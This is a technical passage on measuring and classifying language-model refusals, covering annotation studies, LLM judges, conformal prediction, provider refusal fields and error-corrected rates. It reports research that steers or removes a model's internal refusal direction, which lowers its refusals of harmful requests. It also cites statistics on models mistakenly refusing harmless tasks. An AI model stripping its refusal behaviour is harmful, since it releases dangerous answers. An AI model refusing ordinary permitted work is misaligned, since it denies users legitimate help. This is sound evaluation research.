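To collect refusals, Von Recum and colleagues started with a few known examples, used embeddings to find similar ones in public training and chat datasets, and had a language model check the candidates. They then repeated the search with the enlarged set. This produced 8,650 refusals, more than half of them from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The search may have missed refusals unlike the ones it started from.

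GPT-4o suggested labels for each refusal and one person checked them. In the final labels, 72.4% of the refusals had one category and 25.5% had two. GPT-4o's suggestions may have influenced these figures, so von Recum and colleagues also had four people label 501 of the refusals without seeing the suggestions. The researchers chose these 501 to be as varied as possible, which made them harder to label than a random sample.

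They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but can handle several annotators and several labels per item. Alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.59 between pairs of annotators. All four annotators chose the same single category for 27% of the refusals. For another 10.2%, the annotators collectively used four or more different categories.

Much of the disagreement came from refusals without a clear explanation. Some categories were also hard to tell apart. For example, when a model refuses because it lacks a product's serial number, the number may have been missing from its training data, or the user may have needed to supply it. Annotators can't search most training datasets to find out. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that some people using the list may want to merge the categories for missing information.

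Li and colleagues report far better agreement. Their two annotators labelled 100 replies separately and reached a kappa of 1.0 for both compliance and the stated reason, and an average of 0.953 for the features of phrasing. Their task was easier because they had four reasons to choose from and only had to identify the one stated in the text. Both annotators were also authors of the study, and the team had revised the codebook over three rounds of practice and discussion, so newcomers with only the written codebook might agree less.

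### How well software sorts refusals

The simplest automatic method is to search replies for a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot help with that". Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, compared such a list with a Llama Guard model, which is trained to classify unsafe content. They tested both on replies to 50 harmful instructions, after labelling each reply by hand as refusal or compliance.

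| Method | Refusals identified | Non-refusals identified | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 36% | 100% | 68% |
| Safety model | 84% | 88% | 86% |

The overall figures imply that 25 of the 50 replies were refusals, of which the phrase list found 9 and the safety model found 21. The safety model was clearly better at finding refusals, although with so few replies the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, at 20–55% for the phrase list and 65–94% for the safety model.

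The phrase list would have given a refusal rate of 18% for these replies, when the true rate was 50%. The safety model would have given 48%, because the three compliant replies it wrongly flagged nearly offset the four refusals it missed. On a sample with a different share of refusals, the errors might not cancel, so a measured rate may need correcting.

Phrase lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. A list built around "I'm sorry" would now miss most refusals from these companies' models. It would also count the reply in the landlord case as a plain refusal, even though the assistant wrote the complaint.

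Language models are better judges when the categories are broad. Maskey and colleagues had GPT-4o sort replies into the three classes and used Claude Sonnet 5 to check 270 of them. The two models agreed in 95.2% of the cases that Claude labelled, with a kappa of 0.899. Both models could make the same mistakes, but Maskey and colleagues also checked a sample by hand and found the labels accurate.

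GPT-5.5, the judge in Li and colleagues' study, identified the stated reason correctly in 72 of 77 refusals, with a kappa of 0.860. This provides little evidence about how well it recognises claims of inability, because only 0.8% of all refusals were of that kind and a sample of 77 would be expected to contain about one.

GPT-5.5 was less reliable on some features of phrasing. It matched the human labels in 83% of cases on whether a refusal supplied an alternative, and in 81% on whether the refusal recommended a more acceptable course of action. When Li and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, it identified only 6 of the 20 such recommendations that people had marked and labelled the other 14 as ordinary alternatives.

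#### Embeddings compared with language models

Von Recum and colleagues compared language models with a classifier that works on embeddings. They generated 104,000 artificial refusals, 8,000 for each of 13 categories, and used them to train a logistic regression. For an embedding x, it gives category c the probability

P(c | x) = exp(w_c · x + b_c) / (sum of exp(w_k · x + b_k) over all categories k)

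Unlike nearest-neighbour mapping, logistic regression compares x with a vector w_c learned from examples and adds a fixed adjustment b_c. Training can therefore give more weight to the parts of an embedding that distinguish kinds of refusal.

The researchers then tested how often each method chose the category that most of the four annotators had chosen:

| Method | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
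| Embeddings with logistic regression | 52.47% |
| Mistral Large | 52.10% |
| GPT-4o | 51.10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.90% |
| BERT classifier | 37.00% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.95% |

The top two methods are practically tied, differing by about two replies out of 501. The classifier may have had a slight advantage because it chose from 13 categories and the language models from 16. It cost far less, at an estimated half a cent per thousand refusals compared with about $10 for GPT-4o. For a dataset with millions of replies, that price difference could determine which method to use.

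The 52% agreement is much lower than GPT-5.5's 72 out of 77, but the tasks were very different. The four annotators often disagreed about the 16 categories, and the embedding classifier matched at least one annotator in 78% of cases. The language models in this comparison date from 2024. A current model might do better, especially if it reasons first, which von Recum and colleagues suggest but did not test.

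The tie also doesn't mean simple nearest-neighbour mapping would work as well. The classifier had thousands of examples for each category, and several categories are largely about subject matter, which embeddings represent better than the difference between "not able" and "not permitted".

#### When the judge refuses

Models used as judges sometimes decline to label a refusal. Von Recum and colleagues could not evaluate OpenAI's o1 because it often declined the task, and Claude Sonnet 5 declined to make some judgements in Maskey and colleagues' check. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 left 17 of the 3,200 replies unlabelled. These gaps are small but probably not random, because a judge is more likely to refuse when the exchange contains very harmful material.

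The provider may also block a request before the model writes anything. Providers blocked 9.5% of the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Pro and to Grok 4.20, but none of those sent to the Llama and Qwen models. Li and colleagues left blocked requests out of their categories. Gemini itself refused 55% of the prompts, but the share that went unanswered for the user was almost 65% with blocked requests included. A list for comparing models could include a category such as "blocked by the provider".

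### Whether the categories exist inside a model

People chose all of these categories, so a model may not process refusals in the same groups. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, investigated this by looking at activations, the vectors of numbers a model computes as it processes text. They used three open models with seven to nine billion parameters and 11 types of prompt:

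- six types that raise safety or content concerns, such as hate speech or requests for professional advice
- two types that ask for something the model can't do, or treat it as a person
- two types that are incomplete or have no definite answer
- one type that is harmless but looks dangerous

For each type, they averaged the activations from 32 prompts at a fixed position, usually just before the reply begins. They then subtracted the average for 32 harmless prompts and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction r, which points from harmless prompts towards prompts of that type.

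In Gemma 2, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to 0. The directions formed two main clusters, one for safety and content and the other for missing abilities or information. This split resembles von Recum and colleagues' division between "should not" and "cannot", which also puts missing context under "cannot".

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the model's activations x while it wrote a reply:

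x′ = x + αr

Here α controls the strength. Half of the 200 test prompts were harmful and half were harmless. Without this steering, the models refused 50% of each. With it, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers used. Results for Llama 3 and Qwen were mostly similar. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal rates almost unchanged at 50% and 47%.

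The similarity is partly due to the method. Joad and colleagues generally chose a strength that made the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts, and when nearly every reply is a refusal, the rates cannot differ much. But at lower strengths, the directions still produced broadly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

The wording of the refusals did change with the steering direction. The direction derived from prompts that treat the model as a person made it emphasise that it wasn't human. The one from incomplete requests led to brief expressions of confusion, and others led to moral criticism or warnings about illegality. The test prompts were the same each time, so the stated reason for a refusal can change when the request doesn't. Steering is artificial, but these results are further evidence that a model's stated reason shouldn't be treated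 as the actual cause.

Joad and colleagues looked for what the directions had in common using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small core of features shared across all types of refusal, and many others tied to a particular style or subject. This could explain why different directions all lead to refusal but produce different wording.

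These results give some support to the broad division between "cannot" and "should not", but not to the finer categories. The directions come from prompt types rather than labelled replies, and the prompt types also differ in subject. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model represents a policy reason differently from an ethical one. The models are also small and several years old.

Maskey and colleagues found evidence for distinguishing correct refusals of harmful requests from mistaken refusals of harmless tasks, such as analysing the sentiment of a violent sentence. None of the lists makes this distinction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 at one middle layer. The direction for mistaken refusals also varied from task to task, while the one for correct refusals stayed much the same.

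They then removed the general refusal direction from the activations. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 65% to 20%, but mistaken refusals fell only from 55% to 25%. A separate adjustment for each task eliminated the mistaken refusals, but the model then refused only 30% of the harmful requests. Both methods therefore reduced refusals that the developer would want to keep. The study included only 48 mistaken refusals, and the two groups of prompts came partly from different datasets, so some of the differences may reflect the prompts.

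"I can't help with that" can be a correct refusal or a mistaken one. A developer who wants fewer mistaken refusals needs a separate label for whether each refusal was justified, which an annotator has to judge from the request and the rules the model was meant to follow.

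## When no entry fits

A list of behaviours can go out of date when developers change how they train models. In training GPT-5, OpenAI gave up the choice between complying and refusing, and encouraged the model to be more conservative about unsafe content even when it complies. A list with only "comply" and "refuse" has no entry for an answer that helps but leaves out the risky details. Masking, label scoring and nearest-neighbour mapping without a threshold will still return one of the two.

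The proof that masking cannot lower the chance of a correct answer does not apply when no entry fits, because it assumes the correct answer is on the list.

### The probability that the mask removes

Suppose that someone deletes "other" from the six-entry list, and a network fault then cuts off an assistant's reply after three words. None of the five remaining entries describes that exchange. The table compares the model's first-token probabilities with those in the contract case, where "other" had almost no probability anyway:

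| First token | Contract reply | Cut-off reply |
|---|---|---|
| comply | 0.55 | 0.020 |
| refuse | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| ask | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Everything else | 0.18 | 0.970 |
| "comply" after masking | 0.67 | 0.67 |

After masking, the two cases look the same. The only sign of trouble is the probability that the mask removed, which was 0.18 for the contract reply and 0.97 for the cut-off one. Label scoring loses the same information when it converts scores into shares that add up to 1.

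Software can save this number and use it as a warning. At each step it equals 1 − Z, where Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens. In the earlier example, the mask removed 0.50 at the first token but 0.90 after "ask", so checking only the first token can miss a problem. With a short list, it is simpler to add up the full probabilities of all the entries and subtract the total from 1.

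A model that tends to begin its answers with "The" or "Partial" will trigger the warning even when an entry fits. The warning may also fail to appear when the prompt lists the options, because models then put almost all their probability on those options, possibly even when every one is wrong. Anyone relying on the warning should first test it on labelled cases, including some that fit no entry.

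### "Other" and "none of the above"

The most direct remedy is to add a catch-all entry, so that the model has a valid output when nothing else fits. Models have often failed to use it. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on 300 school mathematics problems with five options each, the last of which was "Something else". When that was the right answer to every problem, the model chose it only 16.67% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy was 83.67% when "Something else" was never the right answer.

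Changing the wording to "None of the above" raised the first figure to 32.33%, but with eleven options it made almost no difference (12.00% compared with 11.33%).

Newer models had the same weakness. *None of the Others* (2025) took multiple-choice questions in English and Spanish and replaced the right answer with a "none of the others" option. Accuracy fell by between 10% and 92.5%, depending on the model, and some models did worse than guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on the original questions but fell far behind o3-mini and GPT-4 Turbo on the altered ones.

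The study concludes that the weakest models rely almost entirely on memorised answers and have probably learned that a catch-all option is rarely right. Part of the drop may occur simply because ruling out every other option is harder than recognising one correct answer. The study tested models from early 2025 or before on exam questions, so it shows that models can neglect a catch-all, but not how often current models do so when labelling behaviour.

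A model can also choose the catch-all too often. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) tests "None of the Above" both as the right answer and as a wrong one. A test of a label list also needs cases where "other" is right and cases where it is wrong, because a model that always answered "other" would get a perfect score on the first kind. Training can change how often a model chooses a fallback option, and it made Li and Wagle's model less likely to do so.

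A catch-all needs a definition like any other entry. In the six-entry list, "other" could include a cut-off reply, a bare "No." and a moral objection, which have little in common. Someone should regularly read the replies labelled "other" and add an entry when one kind keeps appearing.

### Thresholds and out-of-scope detection

Chatbot developers call a message out of scope when it matches none of their listed intents. A classifier trained on those intents usually needs an extra step to reject such messages. A language model can reject them directly if the prompt defines an out-of-scope label. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) tests three open models this way, both alone and combined with a classifier.

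Other recent systems use more elaborate rejection steps. *DROID* (2025) uses two representations of each message instead of one. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) limits language model calls by sending only uncertain cases to the model.

The simplest extra step is to reject a case when its highest probability or similarity falls below a threshold. If out-of-scope cases are rare, even a good threshold mostly rejects cases that do fit. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 replies fit no entry, and that a threshold catches 80% of those while wrongly rejecting 5% of the rest. It rejects 16 replies correctly and 49 wrongly, so about three out of four rejected replies did fit an entry. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the 65 rejected replies, but not if the software discards them.

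A threshold on similarity can also fail because right and wrong matches get the same scores, as they did in the game.

When each entry is given a probability, a low maximum can mean that no entry fits or that two fit about equally well. If "refuse as not permitted" gets 0.48 and "refuse as not able" gets 0.47, a threshold of 0.60 rejects the case, although the reply is almost certainly a refusal. Returning both entries would preserve that information.

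### Sets of candidates with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of entries and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots in a system named KnowNo. The user first chooses an acceptable error rate ε, such as 10%. The method then has four steps:

1. Collect N cases like those the system will meet, and have a person label the right entry for each.
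2. For each case, calculate κ = 1 − (the model's probability for the right entry). A high κ means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the values from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This value is q̂.
4. For a new case, keep every entry with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

With 19 labelled exchanges and an error rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th value is 0.85, the software keeps every entry with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives the contract reply 0.52 for "comply in part", 0.31 for "comply" and no more than 0.09 for any other entry, the set contains two entries and a person has to choose between them. If another reply gets 0.93 for "refuse as not permitted", the set contains only that entry and the software can use it.

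The guarantee holds if the new case comes from the same source as the 19 labelled ones. Its κ is then equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when all 20 values are sorted, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 lowest. If it is, it is no higher than q̂, and the right entry is in the set.

This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. Poor probabilities lead to larger sets, and more cases then need a person.

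The 90% is an average over all the samples that someone might have labelled, and an unlucky sample could give a lower figure. Ren and colleagues therefore label 400 cases and use a stricter setting, so that the target holds for 99% of such samples. By a rough calculation, a target of 85% then requires calibrating for about 89%. Labelling 400 one-step cases took them about an hour and a half.

#### How KnowNo uses the set

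In KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next actions for the robot, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here", and reads the model's probability for each letter. If conformal prediction leaves one action, the robot carries it out. If it leaves several, the robot asks a person to choose. For example, when someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter has a metal bowl and a plastic one, conformal prediction may leave an action for each bowl.

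The list of actions is new each time, but the calculation works the same way with a fixed list. Option E is essential in either case, because without it no set could include the right answer when none of the four actions was right.

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method, which adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a chosen level. They tuned that level so that both methods picked the right plan equally often. In the first test, a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, with a target of 75%. In the second, a mobile robot carried out one-step tasks in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

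| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Toy food | Adding up probabilities | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Toy food | Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Adding up probabilities | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

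KnowNo met its target for plans in both tests and needed less help than the simpler method. In the kitchen test, only 76% of tasks succeeded because the guarantee covers only the choice of action, and the robot could still fail to carry it out.

Ren and colleagues replaced their main model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5 and checked only the plans. GPT-3.5 was strongly biased towards options D and E, so it tended to overuse the catch-all, though the bias towards D suggests that position also played a part. It still picked the right plan 87% of the time, but to do so it had to ask for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L.

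The guarantee fails when new cases differ from the labelled ones. If a developer calibrates on replies from last year's models and a new model gives cautious partial answers, the old q̂ may be too low. The method is therefore weakest just after a list goes out of date, and someone then has to label a fresh sample.

### Asking the user

In the kitchen, asking questions raised the share of completed tasks from 51% to 76%. But it also meant frequent interruptions. In the toy food test, the robot asked at least once in 92% of trials. If a home robot asks this often, its owner may get annoyed and stop reading the questions carefully.

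The guarantee assumes that the person answers carefully. In Ren and colleagues' set-up, the person picks the right option if the robot offers it, supplies the missing action if the right option is E, and stops the robot if the set doesn't contain the right option. If the person picks the nearest option just to get on with the task, the robot again acts on an option that doesn't fit.

A simpler approach is to have the model state whether it is certain. This worked well at some success rates when Ren and colleagues tested it, but the user could not set how often the robot should be right. Having the model list the plausible options itself did worst of the methods they compared.

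An assistant can use the set to word a better question. If the set contains "comply" and "refuse as not able", the assistant might ask a user who wants a certified translation whether an uncertified one would do. It doesn't need to ask when two entries lead to the same action, such as the same stock refusal. When software labels replies after the conversation, the question has to go to a reviewer because the user is no longer there.

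### Safe default actions

If nobody is available to answer, the system needs a default action. The default only helps when the system detects that no entry fits, and the game's threshold let most of the impossible requests through.

The safe default depends on the situation. Standing still is usually safe for a robot, but perhaps not while it is holding a hot pan. For an assistant, refusing is a reasonable default when a request may be dangerous, but it does harm when someone urgently needs medical information.

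The system should also record that it used the default. If it writes "refuse as not able" whenever label scoring is uncertain, anyone who later counts the labels will mistake cases of uncertain scoring for things the assistant could not do. A separate status such as "no match" prevents this.

### Refusals outside the list

A model may refuse to label an item, as some of the judges did with harmful exchanges. If the list has no refusal entry, the model has no valid way to decline. Forced formats can also suppress refusals a model would otherwise have given.

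OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this by reporting refusals separately from the required format. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the documentation for its schema feature, explains that a refusal for safety reasons might not follow the developer's schema. The response therefore has an extra field named "refusal", which a program should check before looking for a label.

When a Claude model refuses a request, the stop reason is "refusal" and the refusal message takes precedence over the schema, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*. The response still has the status code for a successful request, so a program that checks only the status code will look for a label that may not be there.

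Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a further field that gives the policy area behind the refusal. It is a small closed set of its own:

| Category | Kind of request |
|---|---|
| cyber | Could enable harm to computer systems |
| bio | Could enable biological harm |
| frontier_llm | Could help develop competing AI models |
| reasoning_extraction | Asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning |
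| general_harms | Falls under another area of the usage policy |
| *null* | Matches no named category |

The set has two values for cases that fit no specific category. "General_harms" is a catch-all for the rest of the usage policy, and the empty value covers refusals that belong to no named category. According to a billing guide from Anthropic, separate safety classifiers can block a request, and the model can also decline on its own. Both produce the same stop reason, so a researcher studying the model's own refusals has to separate them from the classifiers' blocks.

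One of these categories, "reasoning_extraction", affects the method recommended earlier of putting a reasoning field before the label in a JSON object. Anthropic warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may lead to this refusal, and advises developers to ask for a short explanation instead.

A developer can also have the software send a refused request to another model. Anthropic can do this automatically for most of the models concerned, with up to three alternatives, and the response includes the name of the model that answered. This keeps a service running, but in a study a different model then labels the most sensitive exchanges. Researchers should record which model produced each label and check whether the models label the same way.

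These signals indicate only refusals, so if a harmless exchange matches no entry, the model will normally pick one without warning. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem, saying that a model always tries to follow the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to it. It advises telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a fixed sentence in such cases. With a closed set, that fixed answer must also be an entry, or the schema will block it.

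### Forced choice and apparent opinions

Researchers also use fixed options to find out what models believe or value, and the lack of a suitable option can distort the result. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) makes this case using the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that asks people how far they agree with political statements and offers no neutral answer. Most earlier studies that gave the test to language models had forced the models to choose one of its options.

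Röttger and colleagues found that models gave substantially different answers when nothing forced them to choose. The answers also changed with the wording used to force a choice, with paraphrases of the statements, and when the models could reply in open-ended text. A forced answer is therefore weak evidence of a stable opinion. It may only show which option a model picks when it would otherwise have declined to answer or said that it depends on the circumstances.

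More recent work shows that even a complete list of options doesn't make choices stable. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained a two-billion-parameter Qwen model to do simple web tasks by choosing from a menu of every possible action. They then changed how the prompt presented the task, without changing which action was best:

| Presentation | Top choice changed | Tasks completed |
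|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Menu written as a list | 9.2% | 86.0% |
| New codes for the actions (three versions) | 25.3–30.0% | 57.1–68.2% |
| Fields of the page description in reverse order | 52.0% | 19.2% |

The model was very small and had been trained only on the original layout, so these effects are probably larger than usual. The experiment also tested actions rather than opinions, and didn't compare forced answers with free ones. But it shows that choices from a fixed menu can depend as much on how the options are presented as on the options themselves.

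The same caution applies to behaviour lists. If a researcher asks a model whether it would comply with or refuse a request, the answer shows which of those two options the model picks. To learn what the model does, the researcher has to send the request and label the reply.

### Invalid outputs are part of the result

Some outputs will match no entry even with these precautions. Mu and colleagues argue that dropping them and calculating percentages from the rest changes what the researcher is measuring.

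Mu and colleagues treat a model and the software around it as one system, and define the probability of an action as the total probability of all the outputs that make the software carry it out. When the software can't interpret an output, the system does nothing, tries again or shows an error, so they assign every invalid output to an explicit failure or recovery action.

A made-up comparison shows what happens otherwise. Two models each handle 100 requests:

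| | Comply | Refuse | Invalid | Compliance rate, all runs | Compliance rate, invalid runs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30% | 75% |
| Model B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

Model B complied twice as often, but dropping the invalid outputs makes Model A look more compliant. The 75% describes a system that never produces invalid outputs, but Model A's system does produce them.

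If the real system retries until it gets a valid output, the 75% figure may be right. Mu and colleagues count each retry as a further decision by the model, so the test should include the retries. Model A's outputs are valid 40% of the time, so it would need an average of 2.5 attempts per request. Its later attempts might differ from its first if the software showed it the error.

The same rule applies to "other". Mu and colleagues require any category for leftover outputs to have a defined meaning when the system acts on it. If the six entries govern an assistant, "other" might mean that the assistant sends no reply and passes the conversation to a person. Without such a rule, the assistant's behaviour in those cases depends on how the programmer happened to handle unknown values.

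Different invalid outputs need different actions. For a program that labels replies with the six entries, the rules might be:

| Output | Action | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| "Comply In Part" | Ignore the capitals and accept the label | comply in part |
| Text cut off at the length limit | Retry with a higher limit | The new label, or a failure if it happens again |
| Refusal signal from the provider | Send the exchange to a person | Refused to label |
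| Any other text | Retry once, then send it to a person | Invalid |

The first rule is necessary even with masking, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of values in a fixed list, and a program that compares strings exactly could reject a correct label. For the same reason, no two entries should differ only in capitalisation.

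## Testing the mapping and choosing a method

Error rates measured on someone else's list say little about a new one. Anyone who relies on a closed set has to test it on their own cases:

1. Draw a random sample of real cases and save the model's free output for each. If the system uses masking or label scoring, run the model again without restrictions to get a free output.
2. Have two people separately choose the right entry, or "none", without seeing the system's choice. Record how often they disagree before settling the differences.
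3. Run the mapping with the model, prompt, list and threshold fixed.
4. Compare the results with the human choices, and repeat the test whenever any of those settings changes.

The results for an invented sample of 300 outputs might be:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Outputs that are on the list | 297 of 300 (99%) |
| Coverage | Cases for which people found a fitting entry | 276 of 300 (92%) |
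| Faithfulness | Fitting entries that the system chose | 248 of 276 (90%) |
| Fallback | Cases without a fitting entry that the system rejected | 9 of 24 (38%) |

The system did the right thing in 257 cases (86%), but that figure alone doesn't show what to fix. Low validity means the system needs masking or a better parser, and low coverage means the list needs new entries. Low faithfulness suggests a problem with the definitions or the mapping, and the poor fallback result suggests a problem with the threshold. If the list ends in "other", people choose that instead of "none", and coverage is the share of cases that fit a named entry.

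With 276 cases, the 95% interval for faithfulness runs from 86% to 93%, so another method that scores 91% on a sample of this size isn't clearly better.

### Adding hard cases

A random sample may contain few of the cases that are most likely to go wrong, so the test also needs some written on purpose. For the six-entry list, they could include:

| Kind of case | Free output | Right entry | Likely error |
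|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | "The rules allow this, so the assistant answered" | comply | refuse as not permitted |
| Opposites | "The rules forbid this, so the assistant declined" | refuse as not permitted | comply |
| Negation | "The assistant did not refuse and answered in full" | comply | either refusal |
| Partial case | "The assistant translated the contract but did not certify it" | comply in part | comply |
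| Outside the list | "The connection failed before the assistant replied" | other | refuse as not able |

Test cases with opposite meanings should come in pairs, and a pair should count as passed only if both labels are right. Otherwise, a mapping that always chose the refusal would get half of the paired cases right. Some paraphrases should share few words with the entry they paraphrase, because embeddings depend heavily on wording. Someone who didn't build the mapping should write the test cases.

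Hard cases should be scored separately. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) tested software that labels whether a model has made unsupported claims about something that doesn't exist. Its F1 was 0.916 on 288 replies balanced across models and prompts, but 0.669 on 550 replies selected to include many difficult ones. The second score is useful for finding faults but doesn't estimate performance in ordinary use.

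### When some errors cost more

A confusion matrix counts how often the system chose each entry for each right answer. Suppose that the list governs an assistant, and that two methods each handle the same 200 requests. To keep the table small, it merges the two refusals and leaves out the other entries. The first number in each cell is for method A and the second for method B:

| Right entry | Chose comply | Chose comply in part | Chose refuse | Total |
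|---|---|---|---|---|
| comply | 136 / 116 | 3 / 10 | 1 / 14 | 140 |
| comply in part | 9 / 3 | 9 / 12 | 2 / 5 | 20 |
| refuse | 14 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 24 / 35 | 40 |

Each row shows what happens to one kind of case. Of the 40 requests that the assistant should refuse, A refuses 24 and B refuses 35. Each column shows how often a label is correct when it is chosen. When A outputs "comply", it is correct in 136 of 159 cases, compared with 116 of 121 for B.

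A is more accurate overall, with 169 correct choices (84.5%) against 163 (81.5%). But its most common error is to comply when it should refuse, which could release a dangerous answer. Refusing a harmless request is usually less serious. Someone who knows the service might set these costs:

| Right entry | Chose comply | Chose comply in part | Chose refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| comply | 0 | 1 | 2 |
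| comply in part | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| refuse | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The total cost is the sum of each count multiplied by its cost. The rows for A add up to 182 (5 + 29 + 148). The rows for B add up to 84 (38 + 14 + 32), less than half of A's total, even though B is less accurate.

The penalties are guesses, so it matters how much the choice between A and B depends on them. With the other penalties unchanged, A becomes the better choice only if the penalty for complying wrongly is less than about 1.8, which is below the penalty for refusing wrongly. Readers can therefore prefer B for these requests without agreeing that the penalty is exactly 10.

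The mix of requests also affects the comparison. If 970 of 1,000 requests called for "comply", 20 for "comply in part" and 10 for "refuse", the same error rates would give A a penalty of about 101 and B a penalty of about 285. B's many needless refusals would outweigh the dangerous answers it prevents. The test should therefore use the mix of requests the service will receive, or weight each row to match it.

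Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) propose this kind of reweighting in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*. In their example, a missed positive case carries nine times the penalty of a false alarm. On 100 cases, 20 of them positive, a classifier that never flags anything is 80% accurate but has a total penalty of 180. Another classifier is only 65% accurate but has a total penalty of 75.

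### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

A threshold trades the number of cases the system handles against how often it is right. To choose one, sort the labelled cases by confidence and calculate both figures at several cut-offs. The table does this for 400 invented cases. It counts each accepted error as 5 and each case sent to a person as 1:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Cases accepted | Accuracy among them | Errors | Total cost |
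|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 160 (40%) | 98.1% | 3 | 255 |
| 0.85 | 240 (60%) | 96.3% | 9 | 205 |
| 0.70 | 300 (75%) | 94.0% | 18 | 190 |
| 0.50 | 360 (90%) | 88.3% | 42 | 250 |
| No threshold | 400 (100%) | 83.0% | 68 | 340 |

Plotting the second column against the third gives an accuracy–coverage curve. "Coverage" here means the share of cases accepted, not whether the list has a right entry. If the score is useful, accuracy rises as the system accepts fewer cases. If the curve is nearly flat, as it might be for the game's similarity scores, no threshold will help much.

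The lowest cost is at a threshold of 0.70. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 adds 60 accepted cases, 24 of which are errors. Accepting one of these added cases costs 0.4 × 5 = 2 on average, while reviewing it costs 1. The decision depends on the accuracy of the added cases, not on the average for all accepted cases, which is still 88.3% at 0.50.

If the confidence scores are well calibrated, a formula gives the threshold directly. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of weighing errors against rejections to Chow in 1970. The system should accept a case when

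(1 − confidence) × cost of an error < cost of a review

With costs of 5 and 1, this means accepting cases that score above 0.80. In the table, cases scoring between 0.70 and 0.85 were right 85% of the time. Their scores were slightly too low, which suggests lowering the threshold to 0.70.

The 94% accuracy is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 91% to 96%. Choosing the best row of a table makes the result look better than it is, and a second labelled sample gives a fairer figure. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes methods that use held-out data to choose a threshold that meets a target error rate with high probability.

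### What errors do to a reported rate

Researchers often care less about single labels than about totals, such as the share of requests a model refuses. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of refusals it finds, and its specificity is the share of non-refusals it labels correctly. Together they determine what it reports:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

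In the small test by Yang and colleagues, a safety model had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 88%, and a phrase list had 36% and 100%. If the true refusal rate is 20%, they report:

- safety model: 0.20 × 0.84 + 0.80 × 0.12 = 26.4%
- phrase list: 0.20 × 0.36 + 0.80 × 0 = 7.2%

The safety model overcounts refusals because non-refusals are four times as common and it mislabels 12% of them as refusals. False alarms and missed refusals would cancel out at a true refusal rate of about 43%. Above that rate, the model would undercount refusals.

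Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the safety model, the corrected rate is (0.264 + 0.88 − 1) / (0.84 + 0.88 − 1) = 0.144 / 0.72, or 20%. For the phrase list, it is 0.072 / 0.36, also 20%. The correction fixes the overall rate but not the individual labels, so a developer still couldn't use the phrase list to collect all the refusals.

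A correction can be small. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, it raised the rate only from 26.1% to 26.5% because missed flaws and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

### How certain the corrected rate is

The calculation treats 84% and 88% as exact, but each comes from only 25 replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a standard error that includes this uncertainty:

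SE = √[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − π)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + π² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)

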